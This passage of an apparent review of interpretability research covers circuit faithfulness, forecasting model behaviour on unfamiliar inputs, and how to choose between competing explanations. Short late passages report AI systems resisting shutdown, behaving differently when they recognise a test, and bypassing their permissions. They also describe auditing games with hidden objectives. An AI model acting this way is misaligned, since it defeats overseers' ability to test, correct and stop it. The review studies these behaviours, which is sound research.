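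The full model does receive information about the second "Mary". When the researchers added ten connections to carry this information into the circuit, two for each of five heads, the circuit's faithfulness moved close to 1. For prompts that mention Mary three times, they added twenty. The model still used every component of the original circuit on these prompts, so only the circuit's list of connections was incomplete. But the researchers added the connections knowing which prompts they wanted to explain, so this is evidence that the circuit can be extended, and weaker evidence that anyone could have used the original circuit to predict the model's behaviour beforehand.

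Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses the consistency of a model's circuits across subtasks as a predictor. He measures how much ablating each connection changes performance, and calls the resulting list of importance scores a soft circuit. He then splits a task into subtasks and computes Spearman's rank correlation between the soft circuits for each pair of subtasks. The model's stability is the average of these correlations, or the lowest such average if he splits the task in several ways.

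For addition in Gemma 2 2B, Sun made 64 subtasks, one for each combination of digit lengths, with each number having one to eight digits. When he linked subtasks whose soft circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number. A model that used the rule a + b = b + a would not need to treat them differently, so Sun expected a gap in accuracy between them, and in some cases he found one of more than 20%. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks belonged to one family, so the model also relies on some of the same parts for all of them.

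Low stability is a warning only when the inputs call for the same computation, so a researcher has to know which inputs do. In expressions made only of "not" and a truth value, adding parentheses never changes the answer, yet phi-1.5 (a small model from Microsoft) used different soft circuits for the two forms, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added parentheses. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer: "not (False and False)" is true, but "not False and False" is false. The soft circuits differed there too, as they should, and accuracy held up.

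Unlike the cross-variant scores, Sun's measure compares lists of important connections without checking whether a circuit built from either list reproduces the model. So a search method that always favoured the same connections would make any model look stable. Sun's main evidence is a match between families and accuracies on the same 64 subtasks, which is easier to achieve than a forecast for numbers of a new length. Sun describes the range of tasks and models as fairly limited.

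*Inside-Out* (2026) applies a similar idea to vision transformers with new, unlabelled data. It proposes Dependency Depth Bias, a measure derived from each model's circuit, for choosing the model that will do best on that data before deployment. It uses a Circuit Shift Score to monitor a deployed model as its inputs change.

Both measures correlated better with the models' actual performance than existing label-free measures, which look only at a model's outputs, such as its confidence. The average improvements were 11.0% for choosing between models and 45.3% for monitoring. These gains over other measures don't show how accurate the forecasts are. If they are relative gains, an 11% improvement could mean a rise in correlation from 0.50 to 0.56 or from 0.80 to 0.89, a difference that would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to deploy a model.

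## Direct tests: do the scores predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

The Circuit Shift Score estimates how well a model performs across a set of new inputs, but someone who has to act on a single answer needs to know whether that answer is right. Huang and colleagues tried to predict this from a mechanistic explanation, and also checked whether a higher IIA goes with better predictions. Their study is probably the closest anyone has come to directly testing whether a mechanistic score tracks prediction on unfamiliar inputs.

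### Five tasks and ten shifts

They gave Llama 3 8B Instruct five tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out at least part of the algorithm:

- In IOI, the model has to output the name that appears only once.
- In PriceTag, it has to decide whether a price lies between two bounds.
- In RAVEL, it has to name the country a city is in.
- In MMLU, it has to answer exam questions. The known part of the algorithm covers only how the model picks from a list of options.
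- In UnlearnHP, the prompt tells the model to pretend it knows nothing about Harry Potter, then asks which book a passage comes from. The response counts as correct if the model keeps up the pretence.

For each task they made two changes that left the correct algorithm the same. For example, they replaced American names with those of ancient Chinese poets, added typos, or added a fifth option reading "The correct answer is A". They defined out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to the algorithm because a model's training data is usually unavailable. They also looked for changes that made the model less accurate. Accuracy fell by between one percentage point, for longer Harry Potter passages, and 27 points, for a reworded IOI question.

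### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the algorithm's key variable properly on a new prompt. In IOI, one variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. If the new prompt introduces the poets Li Bai and Du Fu, and Li Bai gives something away, the variable should hold "second". The test copies the activation holding this variable into an ordinary prompt that introduces Anna and Tom, where Tom gives something away. The model normally answers "Anna", but with the copied activation it should answer "Tom", the second name.

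The method repeats this swap on k ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly, and counts how often the result is what the algorithm implies:

score(x) = (number of prompts bᵢ for which N(bᵢ, h ← h(x)) = A(bᵢ, v ← v(x))) / k

The symbols are the same as in the IIA formula, and x is the new prompt. The score is in effect the IIA with x as the only source. A high score suggests that the model used its usual algorithm to answer x, so the answer is probably right.

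Using many ordinary prompts matters because the output also depends on everything in the model that isn't part of the variable. If B stands for this background, then

P(output | v) = Σ_B P(output | v, B) × P(B)

and averaging over ordinary prompts approximates the sum. A variable that gives the expected output against only a few backgrounds gets a low score.

Value probing takes less computation. It trains a linear classifier on ordinary prompts to predict the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", from the activation. On a new prompt, the score is the probability the classifier gives to its most likely value. A score of 0.98 means the activation looks like one the model normally produces, while 0.55 means it lies between the two values and the model's answer is suspect.

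Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that don't use a mechanistic explanation. One measures the model's confidence by the probability it gave to the tokens in its answer. The other trains a probe on the model's activations to separate right answers from wrong ones. Counterfactual simulation doesn't need examples of wrong answers, which can be hard to collect. But for every new prompt it needs k extra runs and the model's answer, so it can only check answers the model has already given.

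They scored all the methods by AUC-ROC, the same measure as the AUC in the probing experiments. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.83. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a method isn't penalised for being overconfident by the same amount everywhere.

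### How well the explanations predicted correctness

Counterfactual simulation gave the best results on eight of the ten shifts and improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table gives one shift for each task. The confidence column uses whichever version of the confidence score did best on that shift, which favours the baseline.

| Task and shift | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe on the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
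|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag, lira sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL, examples all from Suriname | 90% → 72% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, misleading fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The advantage is largest on IOI and PriceTag, where the algorithm is well understood. On UnlearnHP it is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On RAVEL, Huang and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by taking the examples in the prompt from one country at a time. The model was 89% accurate with Vietnamese cities and 72% accurate with cities in Suriname. Between these two cases, the AUC-ROC of one confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739. The AUC-ROC of counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947 for all seven countries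 tested.

Results on familiar prompts poorly predicted which method would keep working on unfamiliar ones. On ordinary PriceTag prompts, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907, so the probe looked like the better choice. On reworded IOI prompts, the score of the probe on the last token fell from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing.

Part of the advantage comes from reading the activation that holds the variable. With Chinese names, the same kind of probe scored 0.806 on that activation and 0.607 on the last token. But on the reworded IOI prompts, a probe on the background did better (0.749) than one on the variable (0.665). Value probing also reads the activation that holds the variable, and it scored only 0.611 with Chinese names, below the confidence score.

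An AUC-ROC of 0.856 can still mean many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose the model gets 90 of 1,000 prompts wrong, and a threshold flags 80% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. That is 72 wrong answers and about 228 right ones, so fewer than one in four flagged answers is wrong.

### Does a higher IIA mean better prediction?

The comparison between causal and non-causal features shows that knowing the algorithm helps predict behaviour, but it doesn't show whether IIA tracks that benefit. Huang and colleagues plotted IIA against AUC-ROC for representations at different places in the model and found a link between the two, which disappears as IIA nears 1.

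The formulas suggest why the link disappears. Huang and colleagues trained the search for the variable on prompts that the model answers correctly, so a high IIA mainly shows that swaps from correctly answered prompts work. Telling right answers from wrong ones also requires that swaps from wrongly answered prompts fail. Suppose the method makes one swap per prompt, and each prompt passes or fails. Then

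AUC-ROC = (1 + share of right answers that pass − share of wrong answers that pass) / 2

If every right answer passes and 20% of wrong answers do, the AUC-ROC is 0.90. If 90% of wrong answers pass, the AUC-ROC falls to 0.55. The IIA on correctly answered prompts is 100% in both cases. This fits the explanation Huang and colleagues gave for the early layers.

Three things weaken this result as evidence that IIA predicts OOD behaviour. The figure's caption describes the comparison as in-distribution, but the text discusses its outlying points as weak predictors of OOD correctness. If the caption is right, the figure shows only that IIA tracks prediction on familiar prompts. Counterfactual simulation is itself a kind of IIA, so some of the agreement between them is built in. Finally, the figure compares different locations for the variables of a single algorithm, so it doesn't show that IIA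 would pick the right algorithm from several.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's attention on familiar inputs alone can predict which rule it will follow on unfamiliar ones. Their results are less favourable to ablation scores.

Like Redwood Research, they trained small transformers to classify sequences of up to 40 parentheses. The counting rule accepts any sequence with equal numbers of open and closed parentheses. The nesting rule accepts only balanced sequences, in which the depth (open parentheses so far minus closed ones) must also never become negative. For example, "())(" satisfies the counting rule but breaks the nesting rule, because its depth is −1 after the third symbol.

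Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could classify the training data perfectly with either one. The test set contained 1,000 sequences like "())(". A network that follows the counting rule accepts all of these, and one that follows the nesting rule rejects them all.

Li and colleagues trained 270 networks with one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, three levels of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and different random seeds. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data, but their behaviour on the test set varied widely. Of the 66 that followed the counting rule perfectly, 61 had one layer. Most two-layer networks came close to the nesting rule, and three-layer networks ranged from one rule to the other.

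Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay followed neither rule on the test set. They accepted a sequence if it began with an open parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. On familiar data, this shortcut would wrongly accept half of the sequences that break the rules, yet these networks classified more than 99% of that data correctly. The researchers think the shortcut is left over from early training and that the network learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Such a component could have almost no effect on an in-distribution faithfulness score and still determine the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

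### Attention patterns that forecast the rule

The forecast came from the final position's attention to each parenthesis. Li and colleagues say that a head tracks depth on a sequence if all the positions with negative depth get more attention than some threshold and all the others get less, or the reverse. They call a head hierarchical if it tracks depth on at least 80% of the sequences that contain both kinds of position.

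Networks with at least one hierarchical head on familiar data were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test set. This wasn't just because some architectures favour both the heads and the rule. The researchers also compared networks with the same number of layers and the same weight decay, in every setting with two or more layers where the outcomes varied widely. The median test-set accuracy of the networks without such a head was never above the bottom quartile of those with one. (Accuracy here means the share of test sequences the network rejects, as the nesting rule requires.)

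This is an association between two groups of networks, and Li and colleagues don't report how often the forecast would be right for an individual network. They also looked for the pattern in the same 270 networks on which they measured the association. One-layer networks never have hierarchical heads, so someone using the pattern would expect them all to count. For the ones that use the first symbol, that person would be wrong about 55% of the test sequences.

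### Ablation in and out of distribution

To test whether the networks rely on these attention patterns, the researchers replaced the attention in every head with uniform attention, which weights all earlier tokens equally. On familiar data, this ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.5% on average. We could treat the ablated network as the explanation that the original only needs to average over earlier tokens. This explanation would look nearly perfect on familiar data, but on the test set the ablation changed many networks' accuracy substantially.

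Across the networks, the ablation's effect on familiar data had a correlation of only 0.24 with its effect on the test set. The correlation may be weak partly because the effects on familiar data are small. With 1,000 validation sequences and an error rate of about 1%, sampling alone moves the measured accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, which is large compared with the average drop of 0.5%. Measuring the effects more precisely might give a stronger correlation, but a researcher with only familiar data would have the same weak signal.

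The direction of the effect on the test set depended on the kind of head:

- Negative-depth detectors always attend more to positions with negative depth. In networks with these heads, ablation made the network follow the nesting rule less closely, so the heads seem to support the rule.
- Sign-matching heads attend to positions whose depth has the same sign as the final depth. In networks with these heads, ablation made the network follow the nesting rule more closely, so the heads seem to hinder it.

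Sign-matching heads were about as strongly associated with the nesting rule as negative-depth detectors were. In an earlier workshop version, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (2024), Kaufmann, Li and colleagues presented such results as a challenge to the idea that only causal intervention can explain a model's behaviour.

The challenge is weaker than it sounds, because the result about hindering applies to heads sorted by their behaviour on the test set. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar data, which a forecaster would have, ablating either kind tended to lower test-set accuracy. The heads used for the forecast therefore mostly seem to help the rule. The two ways of sorting differ because a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar data become negative-depth detectors on the test set.

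Uniform ablation of every head is also an imprecise test because it removes other useful attention patterns. The researchers repeated the ablation one head at a time and found the same trend with smaller effects.

### Why causal scores help in one study and not the other

Huang and colleagues argue that only the features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour, but Li and colleagues found useful signals in features that may not support the behaviour. Both can be right because the studies make different kinds of prediction.

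Huang and colleagues take one model and an algorithm identified in earlier work, and check for each prompt whether the model has carried out the algorithm. A feature that only correlates with correct answers on familiar prompts can stop doing so when the wording changes, as the PriceTag probe did when the currency changed. An interchange test helps because it checks that the output depends on the variable.

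In the parentheses study, nobody knows in advance which rule a network has learned. The forecast is about the network as a whole, and the evidence comes from comparing it with many networks trained in nearly the same way. Learning the nesting rule may leave traces in the attention even if they play no part in the computation, just as a symptom can identify a disease without causing it. Ablation is therefore the wrong test of whether the forecast works. Li and colleagues defend judging an explanation by its predictions, a view called instrumentalism.

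Neither method is easy to apply to a large model whose algorithm is unknown. Counterfactual simulation requires knowing the algorithm, and the correlational approach requires a population of comparable models, which would be very expensive to train at scale. Li and colleagues' forecast is also much coarser, since it gives one expectation for a whole network, while counterfactual simulation can separate right from wrong answers within a single model.

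Huang and colleagues show that an interchange score can identify places in a network that are useful for prediction, at least until the scores approach the maximum. The ablation result from the parentheses networks is more directly relevant to faithfulness. It shows that a small ablation effect on familiar data is weak evidence that the ablated part won't matter on unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate for the ablation on familiar inputs and become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

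### Behaviours found in real conversations

Both studies used tasks that researchers chose because they understood the right algorithm. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explanations on behaviour nobody had planned. This work from Anthropic's Fellows Program judges an explanation by counterfactual simulatability, a standard from earlier work that asks whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on altered versions of the input.

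To apply this standard widely, the team built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline with four steps:

1. The model under study, called the target, answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Another language model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent, which is a language model that can run experiments, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways. It measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
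4. A judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, described a function called randomNum(max, min) that returns numbers up to max + min − 1. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, treating max as the upper limit. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error occurred in only one of 30 answers, which suggests that the original names caused it.

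The team then turned such experiments into a test. A predictor agent reads the original conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. The team counted a claim as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had moved it by at most 15, and left out cases in between. The false claims are plausible because the investigating agent had considered each one promising enough to test.

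Some predictors could also consult a tool that reads the target's activations, up to five times per claim:

- The SAE lists the 15 most active latents at each chosen token, with an automatic description of each.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder is trained to describe an activation in ordinary sentences.

The measure of success is the improvement over an agent that reads only the conversation, which is close to Barez and colleagues' definition of explanation utility. These are the AUC-ROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, for three different models acting as the predictor:

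| Tool | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The tools didn't help with a smaller target, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and tokens, removed the filters that had selected the clearest claims, and had another model spend a night optimising the prompts and settings, but none of these changes helped.

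CHIVE tests whether an SAE helps with forecasting at all, and it didn't, so there was no improvement for a score to track. CHIVE doesn't test whether loss recovered ranks SAEs correctly, because each target had only one SAE and the team didn't vary its quality. Poor descriptions of the SAE's latents may partly explain the lack of improvement, since *AxBench* found that descriptions often fail to match what a latent detects. But the other two tools don't depend on a fixed list of described latents, and they did no better.

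### Why reading activations didn't help

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the claims where the edit mattered and 10% of those where it didn't, mostly to "this edit won't matter". Accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% where it didn't, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

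In one example, a plausible reading of the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", a famous streamer's channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt, and it stopped choosing that channel when the default changed. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor lowered its probability that the default mattered from 0.56 to 0.32. The predictor without the autoencoder had noticed where the name came from.

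In another case the tool helped. Gemma had recommended building a chatbot with a model that can't generate text, and the claim was that reminding Gemma that chatbots must reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The descriptions didn't mention the difference between models that can and can't generate text, so the predictor correctly inferred that the reminder would have no effect.

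A deeper problem is that the tools describe what is present in an activation, while the test is about cause and effect. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues found that the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only three. Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding them to the prediction made from the conversation raised the AUC-ROC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the conversation.

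A commenter on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, suggested another reason, which is that some behaviours may come from simple patterns in the training data, with little internal processing for a tool to detect. The comment was about a model that picked whichever television show came first in a list, perhaps because lists in the training data usually start with the best one.

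### Earlier successes and harder cases

Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because the tools had worked in auditing games. In these games, researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret objective, and test whether an investigator finds it faster or more often with a tool. In one game, the model keeps a word secret. A successful strategy is to look at which concepts are active just before the model replies and pick out those that appear nowhere in the conversation.

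That strategy works because narrow fine-tuning leaves information in the activations that isn't in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is usually a feature of the prompt, so the predictor already has it and only needs to identify that it matters. The tools can therefore succeed in auditing games and fail here, and their success there doesn't show that they can explain ordinary behaviour. Results in auditing games also vary with how researchers trained the model.

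The team acknowledges that the test has limits. A good score would have no direct use, because anyone who can run the target model could make the edit and see what happens. The team also barred the predictors from changing activations, since this would come close to running the experiment. That excluded activation patching and steering, so CHIVE tests neither circuits nor interchange interventions. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

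One of the paper's authors wrote on the forum that he had thought the tools could plausibly help, and that the result made him less confident in them. He thinks the case for interpretability is strongest when experiments on the prompt are impractical. For example, a model may refrain from harm only because it recognises a safety test. Checking this by editing the prompt would require a realistic scenario in which the model could do serious harm, which is hard to build. CHIVE excludes these cases by design, since every behaviour in it has a cause that someone can edit.

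Anthropic uses similar tools for such questions in its system cards, which report on the safety of new models. In their summary of the paper, Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about what a model believed often imply a counterfactual. For example, a report that a model saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought this was illegitimate. They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive until a tool beats the baseline, and suggest that system cards separate what a tool revealed from what the transcript already showed.

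## Which measure should decide between competing explanations?

A whole model always matches itself, so it gets a perfect score as a circuit but explains nothing. Researchers therefore look for a small circuit with a high score. Usually several small circuits score well, so a researcher who finds one with a perfect score can't conclude that a colleague's different circuit is wrong.

### How many explanations pass the same test

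Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard. They borrowed the term from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if data can determine its value. They could search their XOR network far more thoroughly than anyone can search a language model, because it had only two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything else deleted, and 85 of them got XOR exactly right. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose 0s and 1s fit the neuron's activations. They found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

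Méloux and colleagues then started from the algorithm instead. There are several ways to compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, and another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second. The researchers picked two candidate algorithms, searched the network for places that could hold the algorithms' intermediate steps, and found 159 with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

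As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and choosing the sparsest circuit didn't narrow them to one. The researchers ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more node.

XOR is easy for a circuit to reproduce, because apart from noise it has only four inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each of these can be joined to the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many circuits.

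Two 2026 papers report similar evidence from language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports structurally different explanations of the same task that are all faithful, including one with only three edges, none of them uniquely essential. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of pre-trained models. It found that alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

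Researchers disagree about how much it matters which circuit is chosen. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs and found that structurally different circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters were functionally interchangeable, so choosing the wrong one may do no harm. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst makes and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. These results are compatible because the two studies varied different things.

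Some explanations that seem to compete are the same explanation at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves that for any two models with the same outputs, both of their circuits are simplifications of a circuit in some third model. Two explanations therefore need to be at the same level of detail before anyone asks which is right.

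### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A researcher can also test each circuit against a fixed standard. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed three strict tests, each of which starts from the null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better than each other. With the tolerance of 0.1 that they used, the circuit may do better on anything from 40% to 60% of prompts.
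- Independence: when the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what remains has no statistical relation to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit changes its performance more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and delete one of the new edges.

Rejecting one of these hypotheses is evidence of a defect, such as an unnecessary edge. Failing to reject it is weaker evidence that the circuit is good, because a test with too few prompts can miss a defect. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the first two tests miss defects.

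In their two more flexible tests, by contrast, rejecting the null hypothesis favours the circuit. The null hypothesis of the sufficiency test is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits on faithfulness. To reject it at the 5% significance level with 100 random circuits, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of them. The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one.

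Two circuits built into Tracr models passed all three strict tests. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges or half of the greater-than circuit's had little effect on faithfulness. Even so, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.

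These tests help rule out bad circuits, but two rivals can both pass or both fail. The equivalence test also ignores the size of errors. A circuit whose logit difference is 1.5 too high on half the prompts and 1.5 too low on the rest would pass, while one whose logit difference is always 0.01 too low would fail, even though it predicts the model much better.

### Faithfulness to interventions and forecasts on new inputs

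A faithfulness score can separate more competing explanations if researchers state in advance which interventions it covers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with its network of two copying nodes, A and B. Forcing one node to 0 or 1 while the input X is 0 or 1 gives eight cases. {A} and {B} each predict the wrong output in two of them, while {A, B} is right in all eight. Choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't decide between {A} and {B}, since they are equally small.

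This is the best argument for using faithfulness to decide between explanations, because faithfulness scores can detect differences inside the network that no choice of inputs could reveal. But a large model has far too many components to try every intervention, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. The choice of inputs matters too, since in the parentheses networks an ablation's effect on familiar data was only weakly related to its effect on unfamiliar data.

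Forecasts of a model's behaviour on new inputs are closer to what most users of an explanation need. Li and colleagues compare these forecasts to engineering tolerances, which people use to judge when an instrument may fail. Forecasts are also harder to tune, because nobody can fit an explanation to outputs the model hasn't produced yet.

But output predictions can't distinguish between the 85 XOR circuits, which all give the same answers. CHIVE also showed that a prediction can be accurate even when the explanation contributes little to it, so an explanation should get credit only for how much it improves predictions over a baseline.

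### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued for judging interpretability by its results on practical tasks. The team had stopped aiming for a complete reverse-engineering of neural networks, partly because its work on SAEs had gone badly. The team had improved loss recovered at a given sparsity but had not learned what a lower but non-zero error meant for anyone using the SAE. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for grounding research in objective tasks connected to concrete safety goals.

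The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind therefore recommends trying simple methods first and developing complicated ones only when those fail.

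The argument for judging explanations by their usefulness is that researchers can't easily fool themselves about it. A method that finds a hidden problem simpler methods miss is valuable whatever its reconstruction error. But success on a task doesn't show that an explanation is correct, and the researchers who steered Sonnet understood the model very incompletely. Two people with contradictory explanations of the same model could both use the same steering direction successfully, so usefulness is a good way to choose between tools but not between explanations.

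A task can also be a bad stand-in for the real goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark made of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that this kind of planning steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that curiosity-driven work may produce more breakthroughs and wants some of the field to do it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it. This dispute is about which research to do, so it doesn't settle how to choose between two finished explanations.

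For deciding between competing explanations, the team's position is closer to prediction than its name suggests, because it counts a falsifiable prediction as a practical task. In one of the team's studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after instructions to allow the shutdown. The model also had maths problems to finish, so the cause could have been self-preservation or confusion between two instructions. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested confusion, and then stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority. The model then always complied. This result fits confusion well, but it would also fit a weak preference for staying on that a clear instruction could override.

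### Accuracy for a given length of explanation

None of these measures penalises complexity, so the whole model, offered as its own explanation, can do well on the first two. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, account for complexity by turning an explanation into a proof that the model is right on at least a certain share of inputs. A good explanation should guarantee a high share with a short calculation.

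The experiment used 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head in each model pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

The most obvious proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This requires no understanding and amounts to using the whole model as its own explanation. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip cases. Where the explanation leaves a value open, the proof assumes the most harmful one, whereas Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses the least harmful one.

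| Proof | Approximate calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Splits the model into three paths and checks each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Uses the full explanation, without one mathematical trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

Errors that cancel or a lucky sample of inputs can inflate an average score, but not the guarantee. The guarantee also reflects the quality of the explanation. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on how large a number is. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks where this assumption was more accurate.

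The last two rows of the table show the method's main weakness. Both proofs use the same explanation and take about the same amount of calculation, but one guarantee is twice the other because its proof combines the errors more cleverly. A low guarantee may therefore come from a poor proof of a good explanation. The method also doesn't determine how much accuracy is worth giving up for a shorter proof, so it clearly ranks two explanations only when one is better on both accuracy and proof length, or when they are equal on one of these.

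Assuming the worst also weakens the guarantee as the number of unexplained parts grows. Suppose the explained part of a model gives the right answer a lead of 5 logits, and each unexplained part could reduce that lead by up to 2. With two such parts, the lead is at least 1 and the proof works, but with three it could be −1 and the proof fails, even if the errors nearly always cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues call this compounding of errors a key challenge, and they see no guarantee that there is a short explanation of why the errors don't add up. *Evaluating Explanations* describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate any causal-mechanistic explanation, but Gross and colleagues demonstrate them only on this toy task.

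### Real causes or correct forecasts

The choice between these measures depends partly on what an explanation is for. In the philosophy of science, realists hold that a good theory describes things that exist, while instrumentalists hold that it only has to predict what people will observe. An instrumentalist may treat a quark as just a convenient variable in a calculation.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines the field in realist terms, requiring its explanations to consist of real entities and describe a causal process from beginning to end. Li and colleagues take an instrumentalist view, treating the hierarchical attention patterns in their networks as part of a useful model of the networks' behaviour without claiming to have found the true mechanism.

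The same disagreement arose over distributed alignment search. Critics showed that a swap can activate "dormant" pathways, so the explanation may misdescribe how the network works. Defenders replied that the explanation still let people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues think stating the goal of an explanation resolves this dispute. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

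Instrumentalists have difficulty with explanations that predict well until the inputs change. Suppose a model marks emails as urgent if they contain a deadline, and in one company's email nearly every message with a deadline also has an exclamation mark. The explanation "the model responds to exclamation marks" predicts its behaviour well there, and perhaps at other companies too, but it fails on emails from lawyers, who set deadlines without exclamation marks. An instrumentalist who stopped testing after the second company would have trusted the wrong explanation.

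A realist would say that the explanation named the wrong cause, and that deleting an exclamation mark from an ordinary email would have shown this. That is a good reason to look for causes. But the edited email is also a new input, and the explanation's forecast for it was wrong. An instrumentalist who tests forecasts on inputs chosen to break them can therefore also catch the error.

Realists have a similar problem, because a component's role may change on unfamiliar inputs. In the parentheses networks, 23% of the heads that tracked depth on familiar data no longer did so reliably on the test set. Correctly identifying the causal role of those heads on familiar data would not have been enough to predict what they did on the test set.

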